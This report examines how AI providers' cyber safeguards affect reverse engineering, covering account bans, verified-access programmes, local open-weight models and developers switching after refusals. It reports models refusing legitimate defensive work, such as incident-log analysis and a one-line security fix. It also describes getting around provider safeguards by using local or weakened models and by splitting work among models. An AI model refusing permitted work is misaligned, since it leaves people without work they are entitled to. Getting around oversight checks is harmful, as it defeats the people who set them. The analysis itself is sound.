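If a company has 500 employees using one of these models to check software and doesn't set up a `safety_identifier` for each of them, one person's requests could cause all 500 to lose access. With identifiers, OpenAI can suspend only the person responsible, and it says it will do so after human review and warnings. It doesn't promise the same review before suspending a whole organisation. Any company whose staff do reverse engineering therefore has a strong reason to set up the identifiers before anyone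 triggers a flag.

The safeguards also differ for organisations with a Zero Data Retention agreement, under which OpenAI doesn't keep their requests and answers. OpenAI adds checks for these customers that can block a single request, and the error may arrive partway through the model's answer. OpenAI doesn't give the reason, but presumably it has to act immediately because it won't have a stored record to examine later. The threshold for suspending access applies to these customers as well.

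Joining Daybreak doesn't provide Zero Data Retention, so a malware laboratory that handles confidential files has to arrange the two separately. To use GPT-6 Cyber, it will generally also need a system called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI warned in April that its more permissive models might come with limits on Zero Data Retention, especially when customers use them through another company's platform and OpenAI has less information about who is using them and why.

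OpenAI refers to a seven-day period for API restrictions, and a customer who thinks a restriction is a mistake can ask Support to lift it sooner. A hobbyist might wait, but a company analysing malware found on its own network that morning needs a fast decision, and a slow appeal would be of little use to it.

### Verified users who say they were banned

Some users report losing their accounts despite being verified. In late June 2026, a subscriber complained on OpenAI's developer forum in a thread called *Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives*. The subscriber had Trusted Access, used Codex for independent security work and said nothing about this work had changed before OpenAI closed the account. Another user who reported having verified access described the same experience. A third said OpenAI had cited "Cyber Abuse" and a bot had rejected their appeal within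 ten minutes.

Nobody outside OpenAI can check what these people had asked Codex to do, and cyber safeguards may not have caused all the closures. One user blamed a billing problem with subscriptions bought through Google Play. Another pointed to a fault that occurred at about the same time in OpenAI's systems for detecting abuse and fraud. A staff member replied that the team was investigating and had no timeframe to share.

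At least one account closure was a mistake. A user in the thread quoted an email in which OpenAI apologised and said it had "incorrectly deactivated" their account. OpenAI restored the account on the free plan, although the user had paid for a subscription earlier that month. Other users were still having their appeals rejected, and one asked what the successful appeal had contained.

Warnings that OpenAI doesn't explain can also be hard to deal with. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a forum user called sergeykomlev describes building a tool to export account records from their own company's software. Codex wrote the code without refusing. About a day later, OpenAI sent a cyber-abuse warning, then rejected the user's appeal without identifying the prompt or the rule involved.

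A classifier could mistake the export tool for an attack in the same way, even though the tool wasn't reverse engineering. Without an explanation, sergeykomlev couldn't tell which ordinary features to avoid asking for. A staff member said OpenAI would pass on the suggestion to explain such warnings better, but again gave no timeline.

### The autumn restrictions

Reports of account restrictions spread in October and November, as people used AI to take control of their own devices. The best-known case is log4j's, an X user who had used Codex to reverse engineer Samsung televisions. Koebler reported on 10 November that, according to log4j, OpenAI had banned their account for "cyber abuse". Others said OpenAI had warned them or restricted their accounts after they asked Codex to reverse engineer hardware or, in some cases, their own code.

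Tarun Gogineni, an engineer at OpenAI, replied on X that "there is no prohibition against reverse engineering with codex". Gogineni called the blocks "mostly accidental", blamed them on "difficult decision boundaries" and said a fix was on the way.

This fits OpenAI's written rules. Its Cyber Abuse Policy covers breaking into or disrupting computer systems, and dual-use work done with malicious intent or without proper authorisation. Changing the software on one's own television doesn't obviously fall under either, and the Daybreak rules accept ownership as sufficient grounds for testing a system. However, the work can involve getting around a manufacturer's protections or taking control of a device over a network, and a classifier can't verify who owns the device.

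Koebler instead argues that large AI companies are protecting other large companies from customers who want to change their products. The evidence about OpenAI supports Gogineni's explanation better. OpenAI had already admitted closing an account by mistake in June, and some complaints came from developers working on their own software, where there was no manufacturer to protect. But Gogineni said "mostly", so some blocks may be deliberate, and Gogineni didn't say which. An engineer's post on X is also a weaker commitment than a written policy.

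OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced since then that the fix is complete, or how many accounts it restricted by mistake. Its Daybreak pages from late November make no special provision for reverse engineering. On those pages, OpenAI tells people to contact Support if a clearly defensive request is blocked, but this advice is a poor fit for someone whose project is a repair. The apology to Blue members was for the separate fault in identity verification.

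After the February launch, OpenAI said it planned to judge most requests individually. That would address much of the problem even if the classifier remained imperfect, because a mistake would block only one answer and the user could carry on with the rest of the job.

### How OpenAI compares with Anthropic

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence of a flag | Usually a switch to an older model, with a notice; on the API, a refusal unless the developer has turned on fallback | A delay, a withheld answer or a weaker model; on the API, an error and possibly a temporary suspension |
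| Risk to the account | A fallback during security testing is not an account flag, according to Anthropic | Warnings, restrictions and closures; users report several mistaken ones, and OpenAI has admitted at least one |
| Entry for individuals | Defense Access: paid plan, photo ID, description of security work | Daybreak Blue: paid plan, identity check, hardware key, minimum age of 18 |
| Entry for offensive work | Organisations only | Organisations only, with rare exceptions |
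| Treatment of binaries | Looking for vulnerabilities in them triggers a fallback on the strongest public models; malware reverse engineering should be allowed | No published rule singles them out; OpenAI named them as a use for verified defenders in April and May |

Anthropic offers more to a verified malware analyst working alone, because Defense Access includes Mythos 5.2, one of the company's strongest models, while Daybreak Blue makes no difference on GPT-6.2 Astra. For an unverified user who wants to find a flaw in their own router, Anthropic's written rules are clearer, but under them an older model handles the request. OpenAI's rules are more permissive for this request, but the user runs a greater risk of losing their account if a classifier misjudges it. The size of that difference in risk is unknown because neither company publishes how many accounts it closes over reverse engineering.

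## What do other providers and open-weight models allow?

Google explicitly allows reverse engineering in its verified-access programme, which is open to organisations but not individuals. xAI tests whether its Grok models refuse to help with unlawful hacking, but those tests give little indication of whether Grok would help someone repair their own router. When an open-weight model runs on the user's own computer, no company can check the requests, switch the model or close the account, though the model itself may still refuse. The models that fit on a home computer can explain simple functions well but need a lot of supervision on large programs.

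### What Google permits

In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) said it would offer its specialised cyber model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, only to governments and trusted partners, because attackers could also use its abilities. Partners would use it through CodeMender, Google's agent for finding and repairing flaws in code.

In September, Google launched a verified-access programme, the Fairwind Program, alongside a newer cyber model. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) lists the groups Google admits first: governments, operators of critical infrastructure such as hospitals and energy networks, and technology companies whose software many others depend on. The programme already has more than 650 partners.

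Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* names reverse engineering and malware analysis among the dual-use tasks that partners may carry out for defensive or academic research purposes. This is clearer than what Google's two main rivals offer, since Anthropic's tiers don't mention reverse engineering and OpenAI has dropped it from its overview. But making an old printer work with new software is neither defence nor academic research, so a company's project to do this would fall outside Google's wording even if its staff had passed every check.

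Google checks each applicant's security history and record of ethical conduct. Partners must use phishing-resistant sign-in, limit access to their internal security teams, and track which employees use the models. They can't share or resell access. Organisations apply through their Google Cloud account team, so the router owner from earlier sections would have no obvious way to get access. Anthropic and OpenAI have an entry tier for individuals.

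*Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* (Riley, 2026) reports that Google's partners received Argon on 30 September, before other customers, in a version with the cyber guardrails removed. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, warn approved users that safeguards may still block their work. Argon does have separate monitors that follow its reasoning and actions and can stop it if it goes beyond what the user intended. Argon can also write up to a million tokens in one answer, compared with 64,000 for earlier Gemini models, which could help with rebuilding a large program's code.

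Google restricted access to its next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, for less time. Vetted defenders got Carbon first when Google announced it in late October (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model*). By 10 November, paying developers and businesses could use it too (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Widens Gemini 4 Carbon Access After AI Agents Verify Signal Code*). For a reverse engineer, the lasting benefit of Fairwind is therefore likely to be the relaxed safeguards rather than early access, provided Google offers them for Carbon as it did for Argon.

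### Gemini without special access

Most Gemini users get the ordinary safeguards. Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), covers training, checks that run while the model answers, monitoring after release and account enforcement. Anthropic and OpenAI use the same basic layers.

Google's rules forbid compromising security by facilitating phishing or malware, according to *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. The *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* says Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons. A researcher who wants to know how a ransomware sample encrypts files would have a good argument for an exception. But Google decides whether to grant it, and a filter can block the request before anyone considers the argument.

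Google uses automated systems and human review to find misuse, which includes attempts to get around its safety protections. A user who responds to a mistaken block with a jailbreak may therefore commit a real violation, so asking again in plainer terms is much safer.

There is little evidence on how often Google's filters interrupt people, and it is mixed. In Jordan's test of general prompts, Google's filters blocked far fewer prompts than Anthropic's classifier did. However, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for Gemini flagged harmless security prompts nearly ten times as often as ordinary coding prompts. A developer who is rarely blocked in everyday programming could therefore still be blocked often while studying a binary.

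Google Cloud customers outside Fairwind can use CodeMender with publicly available models. Flynn presents this as a way for customers to secure their own code, so it suits a company with a code repository better than someone who has only a finished product.

### What xAI tests

xAI's published safety tests concentrate on crime. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes measures that make the model refuse requests likely to lead to foreseeable harm. The company then checks whether it will help with serious offences, including unlawfully hacking into computer systems and social engineering, which means tricking people into giving away access or information.

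The word "unlawfully" in principle leaves legitimate security work permitted. But a test of criminal requests can't show whether the model helps with legitimate work, because a model that refused every question about binaries would score just as well. xAI claims only that its measures curtail "a majority of the risk".

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) examines malicious use and, separately, how capable the model is at cybersecurity. The second measurement helps xAI judge how useful Grok might be to an attacker. It doesn't tell the router owner whether Grok should help them find a flaw in the update check, and it would be a mistake to treat that as permission. REA supports xAI's coding agent, Grok Build, but this only means that the two programs can work together.

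### Why a downloaded model is different

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google run their main models on computers they control, so they can inspect every request. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers the model learned in training, so anyone can download them and run the model with free software. Qwen, Kimi, GLM, DeepSeek and Llama are well-known open-weight families, and the French company Mistral has also published many such models.

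When a user runs a model's weights on their own computer, a question about a firmware function never leaves that machine. The company that released the model doesn't see the question and has no account to close. It also can't tighten the rules later. When Anthropic added a stricter classifier to Fable 5 in July, it applied to every user of the model, but a company that has released its weights can't recall the copies. Its licence may forbid certain uses, though it has no practical way of knowing what people do in private.

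| | Closed model | Open-weight model on a hosting service | Open-weight model on the user's computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safety classifier | Yes | If the host adds one | Only if the user adds one |
| Fallback to another model | With some providers | If the host sets one up | Only if the user sets one up |
| Account enforcement | Yes | By the host | None |
| Company that receives the code under study | The provider | The host | None |

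A model keeps its trained refusals wherever it runs. Llama 3.3, for example, refused some of the students' requests in the competition data. But modified versions of open-weight models with weaker refusals are in circulation, so a local user who meets a trained refusal may soon get around it by switching to one. A company can therefore learn more from Artificial Analysis's Safety Index scores about an open-weight model's default behaviour than about what a determined attacker could get from it.

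Local models also appeal to people who have never had a request refused. 8kSec's *Reverse Engineering with a Local LLM* gives several reasons to work offline, none related to safeguards. A client's program may be under a confidentiality agreement. Uploading live malware can break the rules for handling it or alert the criminals who wrote it. Serious malware laboratories often keep their analysis machines off the internet, so even the most permissive cloud model can't be used on them.

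### How much memory a local model needs

The main obstacle is memory. The size of a model's parameters in gigabytes is roughly the number of parameters in billions times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. Developers often release parameters at 16 bits each, and users compress them to 8 or 4 bits with some loss of quality.

| Parameters | 4 bits each | 8 bits each | 16 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
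| 9 billion | 4.5 GB | 9 GB | 18 GB |
| 35 billion | 17.5 GB | 35 GB | 70 GB |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | 1,000 GB | 2,000 GB |

The computer also needs memory for the conversation, the decompiler and everything else running. In *Large Workflows with Local LLMs* (2026), Haubris, of the security firm TrustedSec, chose Qwen models with 35 billion and 9 billion parameters so that a Mac with 64 GB of memory could run everything. Such a Mac is expensive for a personal computer, but a professional might already own one.

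The larger model, qwen3.5-35b-a3b, is practical on a desktop because it uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token, as the "a3b" in its name indicates. All 35 billion have to be in memory, but the computer does far less arithmetic than for an ordinary model of that size, so answers arrive much faster.

Haubris found that models with 20 to 35 billion parameters did far better at programming than those with 4 to 9 billion. For summarising text that the user had supplied, the small models were much quicker and not noticeably worse. A small model on an ordinary laptop might therefore produce readable descriptions of individual functions, but it is unlikely to be able to rebuild the program.

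### Renting an open-weight model

The largest open-weight models don't fit on a home computer. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, which take up around 500 GB even at 4 bits each. Most people who want to use a model that large pay a hosting service that runs it on its own machines.

Using an open-weight model through a hosting company gives up much of the benefit of running it locally. The host receives the prompts, including any decompiled code in them, and can filter or record them. It can also suspend a customer. Two hosts may offer the same model under different rules, so a developer who reads that "Kimi allows" something needs to know whether the writer ran it locally and, if not, which company hosted it.

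A hosted open-weight model still gives the customer more choice than a closed one. If one host's filter keeps blocking a printer-driver project, the developer can use the same model on another host. Someone whose work triggers Anthropic's classifier can reach Claude through another company's cloud service, but Anthropic's safeguards apply there too. Switching hosts doesn't solve confidentiality problems, though. A malware analyst who promised a client not to share a file would break that promise by uploading it to any host.

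### One function on a local model

8kSec, which sells security courses, published a test that readers can repeat. It wrote a small program for Apple's ARM64 processors that accepts a licence key if the numerical codes of the key's characters add up to 1,337. It then disassembled the function that checks the key and gave the resulting assembly code to a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model running offline.

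In a couple of seconds, the model produced a correct explanation of the function, which adds up the character codes and compares the total with 1,337. The explanation also covered how the program treats each character as a signed number, so some unusual characters would lower the total. 8kSec then tested the explanation by making a key from ten `~` characters (code 126) and one `M` (code 77), which gives 10 × 126 + 77 = 1,337. The program accepted the key.

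Next, 8kSec asked for a script to bypass the licence check while the program was running. The model wrote one that makes the function report success whatever key the user enters, though it used an outdated command that 8kSec advises readers to replace. Models seem more likely to refuse requests for usable output like this than requests for an explanation. But this was only one request, and 8kSec had written the target program itself.

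The task was also among the easiest in reverse engineering. 8kSec compiled the program without optimisation and left the names in, so the function appeared in the disassembly as `check_license`. Commercial programs are rarely released that way. 8kSec warns that accuracy drops sharply on optimised or obfuscated code, which is where analysts most need help.

Its advice on prompts is useful for any small model. It recommends supplying a whole function, asking for a fixed output format, and telling the model to flag any value whose source it can't determine. Decompiled code works better than raw assembly because 60 lines of assembly often become 8 to 12, so the model is less likely to lose track.

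Checking the answer is harder outside a test. A wrong guess about a licence key does no harm, because the program rejects it. But if the router owner trusts a wrong explanation of the update check and installs an altered file, the router may never start again.

### Thousands of functions

A local model can also work through a program overnight. 8kSec provides a script that sends each function from a disassembler to the model for a summary and a name, then saves the answers in the project. The example run covers a payment program with 4,213 functions in 3 hours and 12 minutes, or less than three seconds per function, with no charge for the model.

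8kSec expects some of the names to be wrong and uses them as an index to help the analyst pick the twenty or so functions worth reading closely. This is a sensible use of a fallible model, but if the most important function is given a routine name like `format_date`, an analyst may skip it when they would have looked into it had it been unnamed.

The script handles each function separately, so the model can't take into account how they fit together. Haubris tried a more ambitious setup, in which the model operates Ghidra through MCP and chooses what to look at next. On larger binaries, the model started getting names wrong after a while. Some models repeated failing tool calls until the conversation filled up, and continued after the software condensed it. Most of the local models Haubris tried had a context limit of 256,000 tokens or less, and filling it could make the answers worse.

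Haubris's solution was a small Python library that divides a long job into short ones. A local model, qwen3-coder-next, wrote much of it, though Haubris had to fix one of the connections to MCP by hand. The library has the model label each function, clean up its code and look for bugs. It then summarises functions in groups of up to ten and builds an overview of the program from those summaries.

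The first real test was a binary with more than 700 functions. Haubris had the local model write the controlling script, and the first three versions got stuck in endless tool calls. Clearer instructions reduced the problem, and a time limit made the script skip functions where it got stuck. With a second binary, which had more than 10,000 functions, a single tool call sometimes returned so much data that the model timed out, so Haubris told the model to avoid the tools most likely to cause this and set another time limit.

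The library eventually annotated binaries and produced a plausible overview of a practice malware sample. In a separate test on C and C++ source code, the bugs that Haubris spot-checked were real. These results show the method can work, but a few spot checks aren't enough to estimate an error rate, and bugs are easier to find in source code than in a binary.

Haubris also found that telling a model which tools it may use isn't enough, because some models guessed the names of tools they hadn't been offered. The library therefore checks every call before running it and has no built-in way to run shell commands. These precautions matter more on a local machine, where the user has given up the provider's protections along with its restrictions. Google says Argon resists hidden instructions in the material it reads better than any of its earlier models, and monitors can interrupt it. Someone who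 gives a malware sample to a local model has to supply similar protections, and limiting the model's tools is a good start.

### How local models compare with closed ones

Neither practitioner tested a closed model on the same task, so their tests can't measure the gap between open and closed models. The closest direct comparison is *CrackMeBench*, in which an early preview of Kimi K2 scored lower than both closed models. Kimi K2 is roughly thirty times the size of the Qwen models in the two local tests, so its score is weak evidence of what a model can do on a 64 GB computer.

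Google's best figure comes from SEC-bench Pro, which tests work on software vulnerabilities, a field related to reverse engineering. Google says Carbon scored 88.2% and beat rival models. A model can be excellent at finding and repairing flaws without being equally good at working out what a program does from its binary, so the score is at best a rough guide for someone trying to understand a printer driver.

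Haubris, who has used both closed and local models, thinks closed models have the clearest advantage on large binaries, because they can take in far more of a project at once, but found local models "extremely capable" on smaller jobs. 8kSec likewise ranks a model of about 30 billion parameters below the best closed ones and concludes that checking its answers matters more.

Flynn is harsher, arguing that small open-weight models may struggle with complex repairs and force teams to build their own tools. Google sells the alternative, so it has a reason to say this. But Haubris did have to build a library before a local model could process a large binary. TrustedSec has published that library, so others can now avoid that work.

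Local models are cheaper for repetitive work. Talos paid about 66 cents for each function that Claude 3.7 Sonnet named. At that rate, naming 4,213 functions would cost about $2,800, while 8kSec's run took three hours on a computer it already had and cost only the electricity. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because Talos used Claude to explore the program in one long conversation, while 8kSec's script sent a short, separate prompt for each function. A closed model would also be much cheaper with short, separate prompts.

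The price of the model hardly matters for a single hard function. Elastic Security Labs paid 43 cents for Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an unprotected program, while a computer with 64 GB of memory costs thousands of times as much. A hobbyist with one broken device would save money by using a closed model, if its safeguards allow the work. An analyst who already owns the hardware can run a local model on thousands of routine functions and use the paid model only for the few that the local one gets wrong.

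## Do refusals change which tools developers use?

Since July 2026, several named people and organisations have said that blocked requests led them to use an open-weight model, usually a GLM model from the Chinese company Z.ai. These are individual accounts without survey or usage data, so they can't show how many developers have switched. Most concern security work other than reverse engineering, and some of the people involved still use closed models for part of their work.

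### The July reports

The best-documented case is Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and datasets. In July, a system of AI agents broke into its servers through a malicious dataset. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff had to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried commercial models, but safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. They then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and finished the job in hours instead of the usual days. Fortune (2026) reports that the company later named Anthropic's Opus and Fable as the models that had refused much of the work.

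Refusals clearly caused this switch. Hugging Face also mentions confidentiality, but only as a "second benefit". However, this was a single emergency, and the company doesn't say it stopped using Claude for other work. It was also unusually well prepared to run an open-weight model, since distributing such models is its business.

Coursera co-founder Andrew Ng soon reported something similar. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes his team's security review of OpenWorker, an open-source agent they had just released. The team tried Claude Code with Fable 5 and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol. Codex mapped out possible attacks and then refused to go further, while Claude Code tried to switch to a less capable model. The team finished the review with Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, running in OpenWorker itself.

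Ng was promoting OpenWorker and campaigning for open models at the time, so the refusals helped his case, but that is no reason to doubt that they happened. Anthropic has since relaxed its rules for source code, so the same review might be allowed today.

The claim that researchers were leaving in larger numbers comes from a TechCrunch report of 23 July. Antipov (2026), in *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей*, links to it, and Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) covers the same interviews in French. The main source for the claim is Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat. He complained that the models' limits seemed to change from day to day, even for verified users, and said this was pushing serious researchers towards GLM and other models they could run themselves.

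The interviews don't fully support Begeek's headline that OpenAI and Anthropic are driving researchers away. Thompson was describing what other people did. An anonymous researcher at a smartphone component maker said Anthropic's tools became almost useless once they detected security work, but neither Antipov nor Begeek mentions a replacement tool.

Paolo Stagno, chief technology officer of the exploit dealer Crowdfense, described using local models to find vulnerabilities and write exploits, because a valuable flaw could leak from a cloud service or end up in training data. Stagno's team still uses the leading cloud models for reverse engineering. This is the clearest evidence about reverse engineering in the July coverage, and it comes from a team that hadn't switched to local models for that work.

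### The November reports

The November reports are more relevant because they concern people taking devices apart. Koebler wrote that people doing this work were moving to models that wouldn't lock them out. The clearest named example is Matt Brown, a penetration tester at Brown Fine Security. VPNLab.io's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026) reports that he was buying hardware to run models locally and had used GLM 5.3 to find hidden Bluetooth commands in a gas monitor on a propane tank.

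Brown said that the large companies' rules "will randomly change without warning on the same model". Thompson had made a similar complaint in July. Unpredictable rules may do more to drive professionals away than strict ones, because professionals can plan around a refusal they expect but may miss a deadline if the model stops halfway through a client's job.

The ./techtipsy engineer also ended up using GLM 5.3, rented from a European host, after Claude Code interrupted a one-line security fix. GLM 5.3 confirmed the flaw, helped repair it and checked that the repair worked. The refusal clearly led the engineer to use another model, though the work was on source code.

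Cornelißen also wrote that security consultants were moving to GLM, but cited Koebler's article, so this is the same evidence again.

Account bans leave people less choice than refusals do, because someone who loses an account has to find another tool or stop, even if they would have put up with the occasional refusal. VPNLab.io reports that log4j, the X user who worked on Samsung televisions, said the ban cost about $500. It isn't clear what log4j used afterwards.

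### Would they have switched anyway?

Open-weight models improved quickly while safeguards got stricter. In June, the month Anthropic released Fable 5, the security company Graphistry said GLM-5.2 was the first open-weight model it had tested that it would recommend for "frontier-like" security work, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, and beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Some developers would probably have tried GLM that summer even if Claude had never refused their requests.

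But better open models also make refusals more likely to cause a switch. A developer blocked in 2025 might have put up with it because the alternatives were poor. By late 2026 a good open model was available, so the same refusal could be enough to make them leave. When both were necessary for a particular move, it makes little sense to ask whether refusals or model quality caused it.

Developers may also choose a model for its price or privacy. A rise in GLM downloads wouldn't show which of these motives was behind it, and would leave out people who pay a host to run the model. REA's popularity is no better as evidence, because the same tool works with Claude Code, Codex and several other agents.

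Anthropic and OpenAI could measure the effect of blocking much better than outsiders can, by comparing users whose requests scored just below the blocking threshold with users whose requests scored just above it. The two groups should be very similar except that one was blocked, so if fewer of the blocked users were still active a month later, the block would be the most likely reason. The companies still wouldn't know which tools the users who left had moved to.

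### What a blocked developer can do

A developer whose request is blocked has five main options, and many will combine them.

| Option | Main cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the fallback model | Worse results on hard tasks | The fallback may refuse too |
| Apply for verified access | Identity checks, waiting and often data retention | Rejection, or further blocks after approval |
| Split the work among models | Time spent dividing it up | The cloud provider still learns something about the project |
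| Use an open-weight model | Hardware or hosting fees | More mistakes, especially on large programs |
| Work by hand | Many hours of skilled labour | Missing the deadline |

Accepting the fallback is the easiest option, but an older model can be much worse at analyzing binaries. Popular AI (2026), in *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of SRE-Bench, a set of binary challenges, on the first attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the previous generation, solved 55.9% on the first attempt and only 68.7% with four attempts. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to use this pair for fallbacks, but the scores suggest how much a single generation can matter. The older model is probably only slightly worse at naming functions or explaining short ones.

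Developers can use a closed model without sending it sensitive material by splitting the work between it and a local model. Nohl tested this in *Beyond Fable* on the source code of two web applications. A cloud model received only information such as the file list and database structure, which it used to write detailed instructions for a security review. A 35-billion-parameter Qwen model running on a MacBook with 32 GB of memory then read the code and followed the instructions, and the cloud model combined the results into a report.

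The local model finished each review in under 90 minutes. On a financial application, it reported 49 problems, compared with 43 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 49 for GLM-5 once duplicates were removed. On a voting application, it reported 34, compared with 26 for Claude and 19 for GLM-5. Some of the reported problems may be wrong, so these counts don't prove that the small model was better. Much of the improvement came from dividing the job into focused steps, which also raised Claude's count on the financial application from 22 to 43.

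Nohl's motive was to protect clients' code, but the method also helps with refusals. Fable 5 did the planning and the final report without refusing or falling back, because neither task required it to handle an exploit. The method would be harder to use on a binary. The planner can learn a lot from a list of source files, but a binary without names may give it little more than some readable text and a list of imported functions. File names and structure can also be confidential, and Nohl promises only that the source code stays on the machine.

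Nohl gave the cloud model work that it did not refuse, which is different from splitting a prohibited request into innocent-looking pieces. Someone who disguises a request to get past a classifier may break the provider's rules and lose their account.

An open-weight model gives the developer the most control. Cisco Talos argues that most security teams cannot realistically build and run a model as good as the leading closed ones because of the computing power and expertise required. That is true of the largest models, but a much smaller one can be useful, as Nohl showed on a laptop. Renting a large open-weight model, as the ./techtipsy engineer did, avoids buying hardware, though the host receives the code.

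Developers who run downloaded models to avoid refusals also depend on what Z.ai and similar companies choose to release. Axios reports that Z.ai initially gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners. Developers can keep a model they have already downloaded, but they can't be sure of getting the next one. As Cornelißen points out, running a model locally also doesn't change whether the developer may legally take the firmware apart.

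Researchers can do some work by hand and still use AI for the rest. Giuseppe Cali, another researcher in the July coverage, uses AI to understand code and write supporting tools, but not to find or exploit bugs. Researchers who work this way rarely need the output that safeguards are most likely to block. Doing everything by hand is much slower, as G DATA's analyst found with the decryption script.

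Whichever option they choose, professionals should test it before they need it. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an incident. Cisco Talos recommends tracking how often each model refuses. A team could also use those figures to judge whether refusals are frequent enough to justify buying hardware.

### A consultant with a client's firmware

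Suppose a solo consultant has two weeks to examine a heating controller for its manufacturer. The contractor who wrote the firmware has gone out of business, and the manufacturer has only the binary. It wants to know what the controller sends over the internet and whether an outsider could take it over.

The consultant's choice of tools depends first on the confidentiality agreement. If it forbids sharing the firmware with third parties, the consultant can't upload it to Anthropic, OpenAI or a company that hosts GLM. That leaves a local model and manual work, however permissive the cloud models are. If the manufacturer allows uploads, the consultant can ask Claude Opus 5.5 what the controller sends. A classifier may still interrupt, but Anthropic's written rules don't restrict that question. Looking for a way to take over the controller is vulnerability analysis of a binary, so those requests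 would go to Opus 4.8.

Getting verified access would take the consultant more than half of the two weeks, even if Anthropic met its targets. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days. Client work needs a second approval, which Anthropic aims to decide in about a week, and the consultant can apply for it only after receiving the first. Using the relaxed safeguards on the client's firmware before the second approval would break the programme's terms and could get the consultant removed.

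The consultant would apply to run a managed service. Anthropic limits these services to code and systems that the client owns or operates, so the controller should qualify. The manufacturer would normally have to accept that Anthropic stores the data, and the consultant would probably have to apply as a business, not as an individual. But Anthropic approves each service rather than each client, so the consultant should be able to use the approval for later jobs.

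If the consultant then suspects a flaw and wants a working exploit to prove it, that falls under Red Team Access. A one-person company may not qualify, so even after two approvals the consultant may have to write the exploit by hand or with an open-weight model.

For this job, starting with a local model is the most practical choice. It can label the firmware's functions overnight, and the consultant can then read the important ones and test any suspected flaw on a spare controller. A cloud model can help plan the work and draft the report if the prompts contain nothing confidential. This approach is cheap for a consultant who already owns a computer with enough memory. One who doesn't would have to decide whether a single contract justifies buying one, or ask the manufacturer to permit uploads and accept Opus 4.8.

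### Tool makers who depend on one provider

Companies that build reverse-engineering tools on someone else's model have less control than a consultant does. If Anthropic tightens a classifier, their product can start refusing work overnight, and their customers will blame the product. Verification doesn't fully solve this. The security company ArmorCode joined Anthropic's programme in August, but *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes access for ArmorCode's own research and engineering teams. That is different from letting customers use a less restricted Claude.

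Anthropic's rules for such products are also changing quickly. In an October version, Anthropic said it was not yet reviewing applications for any product that customers use themselves, but it now accepts applications for some defensive ones. A company can therefore apply to sell a scanner that returns a fixed report, but still can't apply to sell a tool that lets customers question the model about a binary.

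Tool makers can protect against refusals by supporting several models. REA users can keep their decompiler and change the agent, and Ng's team could switch to GLM partly because OpenWorker didn't depend on one company's model. Tool makers then have to do more testing, because prompts that work well with Claude may need rewriting for a smaller model. Nohl had to break the review into six self-contained tasks for the two local models, while Claude could work from a general instruction.

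Decomp.wtf, a tool for decompiling games with AI, was one of two projects that closed during the autumn. VPNLab.io reports that the tool's author attributed the closure to objections from people in the decompilation community and said no AI company had applied pressure. Koebler mentioned the closure alongside the account bans, which could give the impression that they were connected. The code is still on GitHub under a licence that lets others reuse it.

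The other was decomp.dev, a separate site where volunteers tracked their progress recreating the source code of games. It announced its closure on 15 October. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, quotes its administrator, known as Encounter, as saying that AI had "broken" the community side of decompilation. Models such as GPT-6 Astra had greatly sped up work that used to take years. People with an AI subscription were copying volunteers' unfinished projects and rushing out barely working versions of the games. Encounter could no longer tell which projects were mainly the work of humans. The site closed because AI models were doing too much decompilation, whereas a wave of refusals would have reduced it.

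## Do the safeguards prevent enough harm to justify their cost?

Safeguards are easier to justify when they stop a model from writing a working exploit than when they interrupt someone who only wants to know how a device works. Attackers use AI for reverse engineering, and the strongest models are dangerous without safeguards. But any judgment of whether the safeguards are worthwhile is partly guesswork, because nobody has published a measure of how many attacks they prevent or how much time legitimate users lose to them.

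### What attackers have done with AI

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes the misuse that most resembles ordinary reverse engineering. A Chinese-speaking espionage group connected Claude to a decompiler and had it search the firmware of network appliances for flaws around the clock. In one month, it found more than a dozen possible zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the manufacturer. Two of the group's members were undergraduates. A hobbyist can connect a model to a decompiler in much the same way with one REA command.

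Reverse engineering can also do harm without finding a flaw. Another group, which Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, stole the development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days taking the system apart. It learned who supplied the parts and found details of an unannounced product.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a broader set of 832 accounts that the company banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Two-thirds of them had used Claude to develop malware. The share that the researchers rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six, although they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The sample includes only accounts with enough detail to analyse, so the figures don't show how common misuse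 is.

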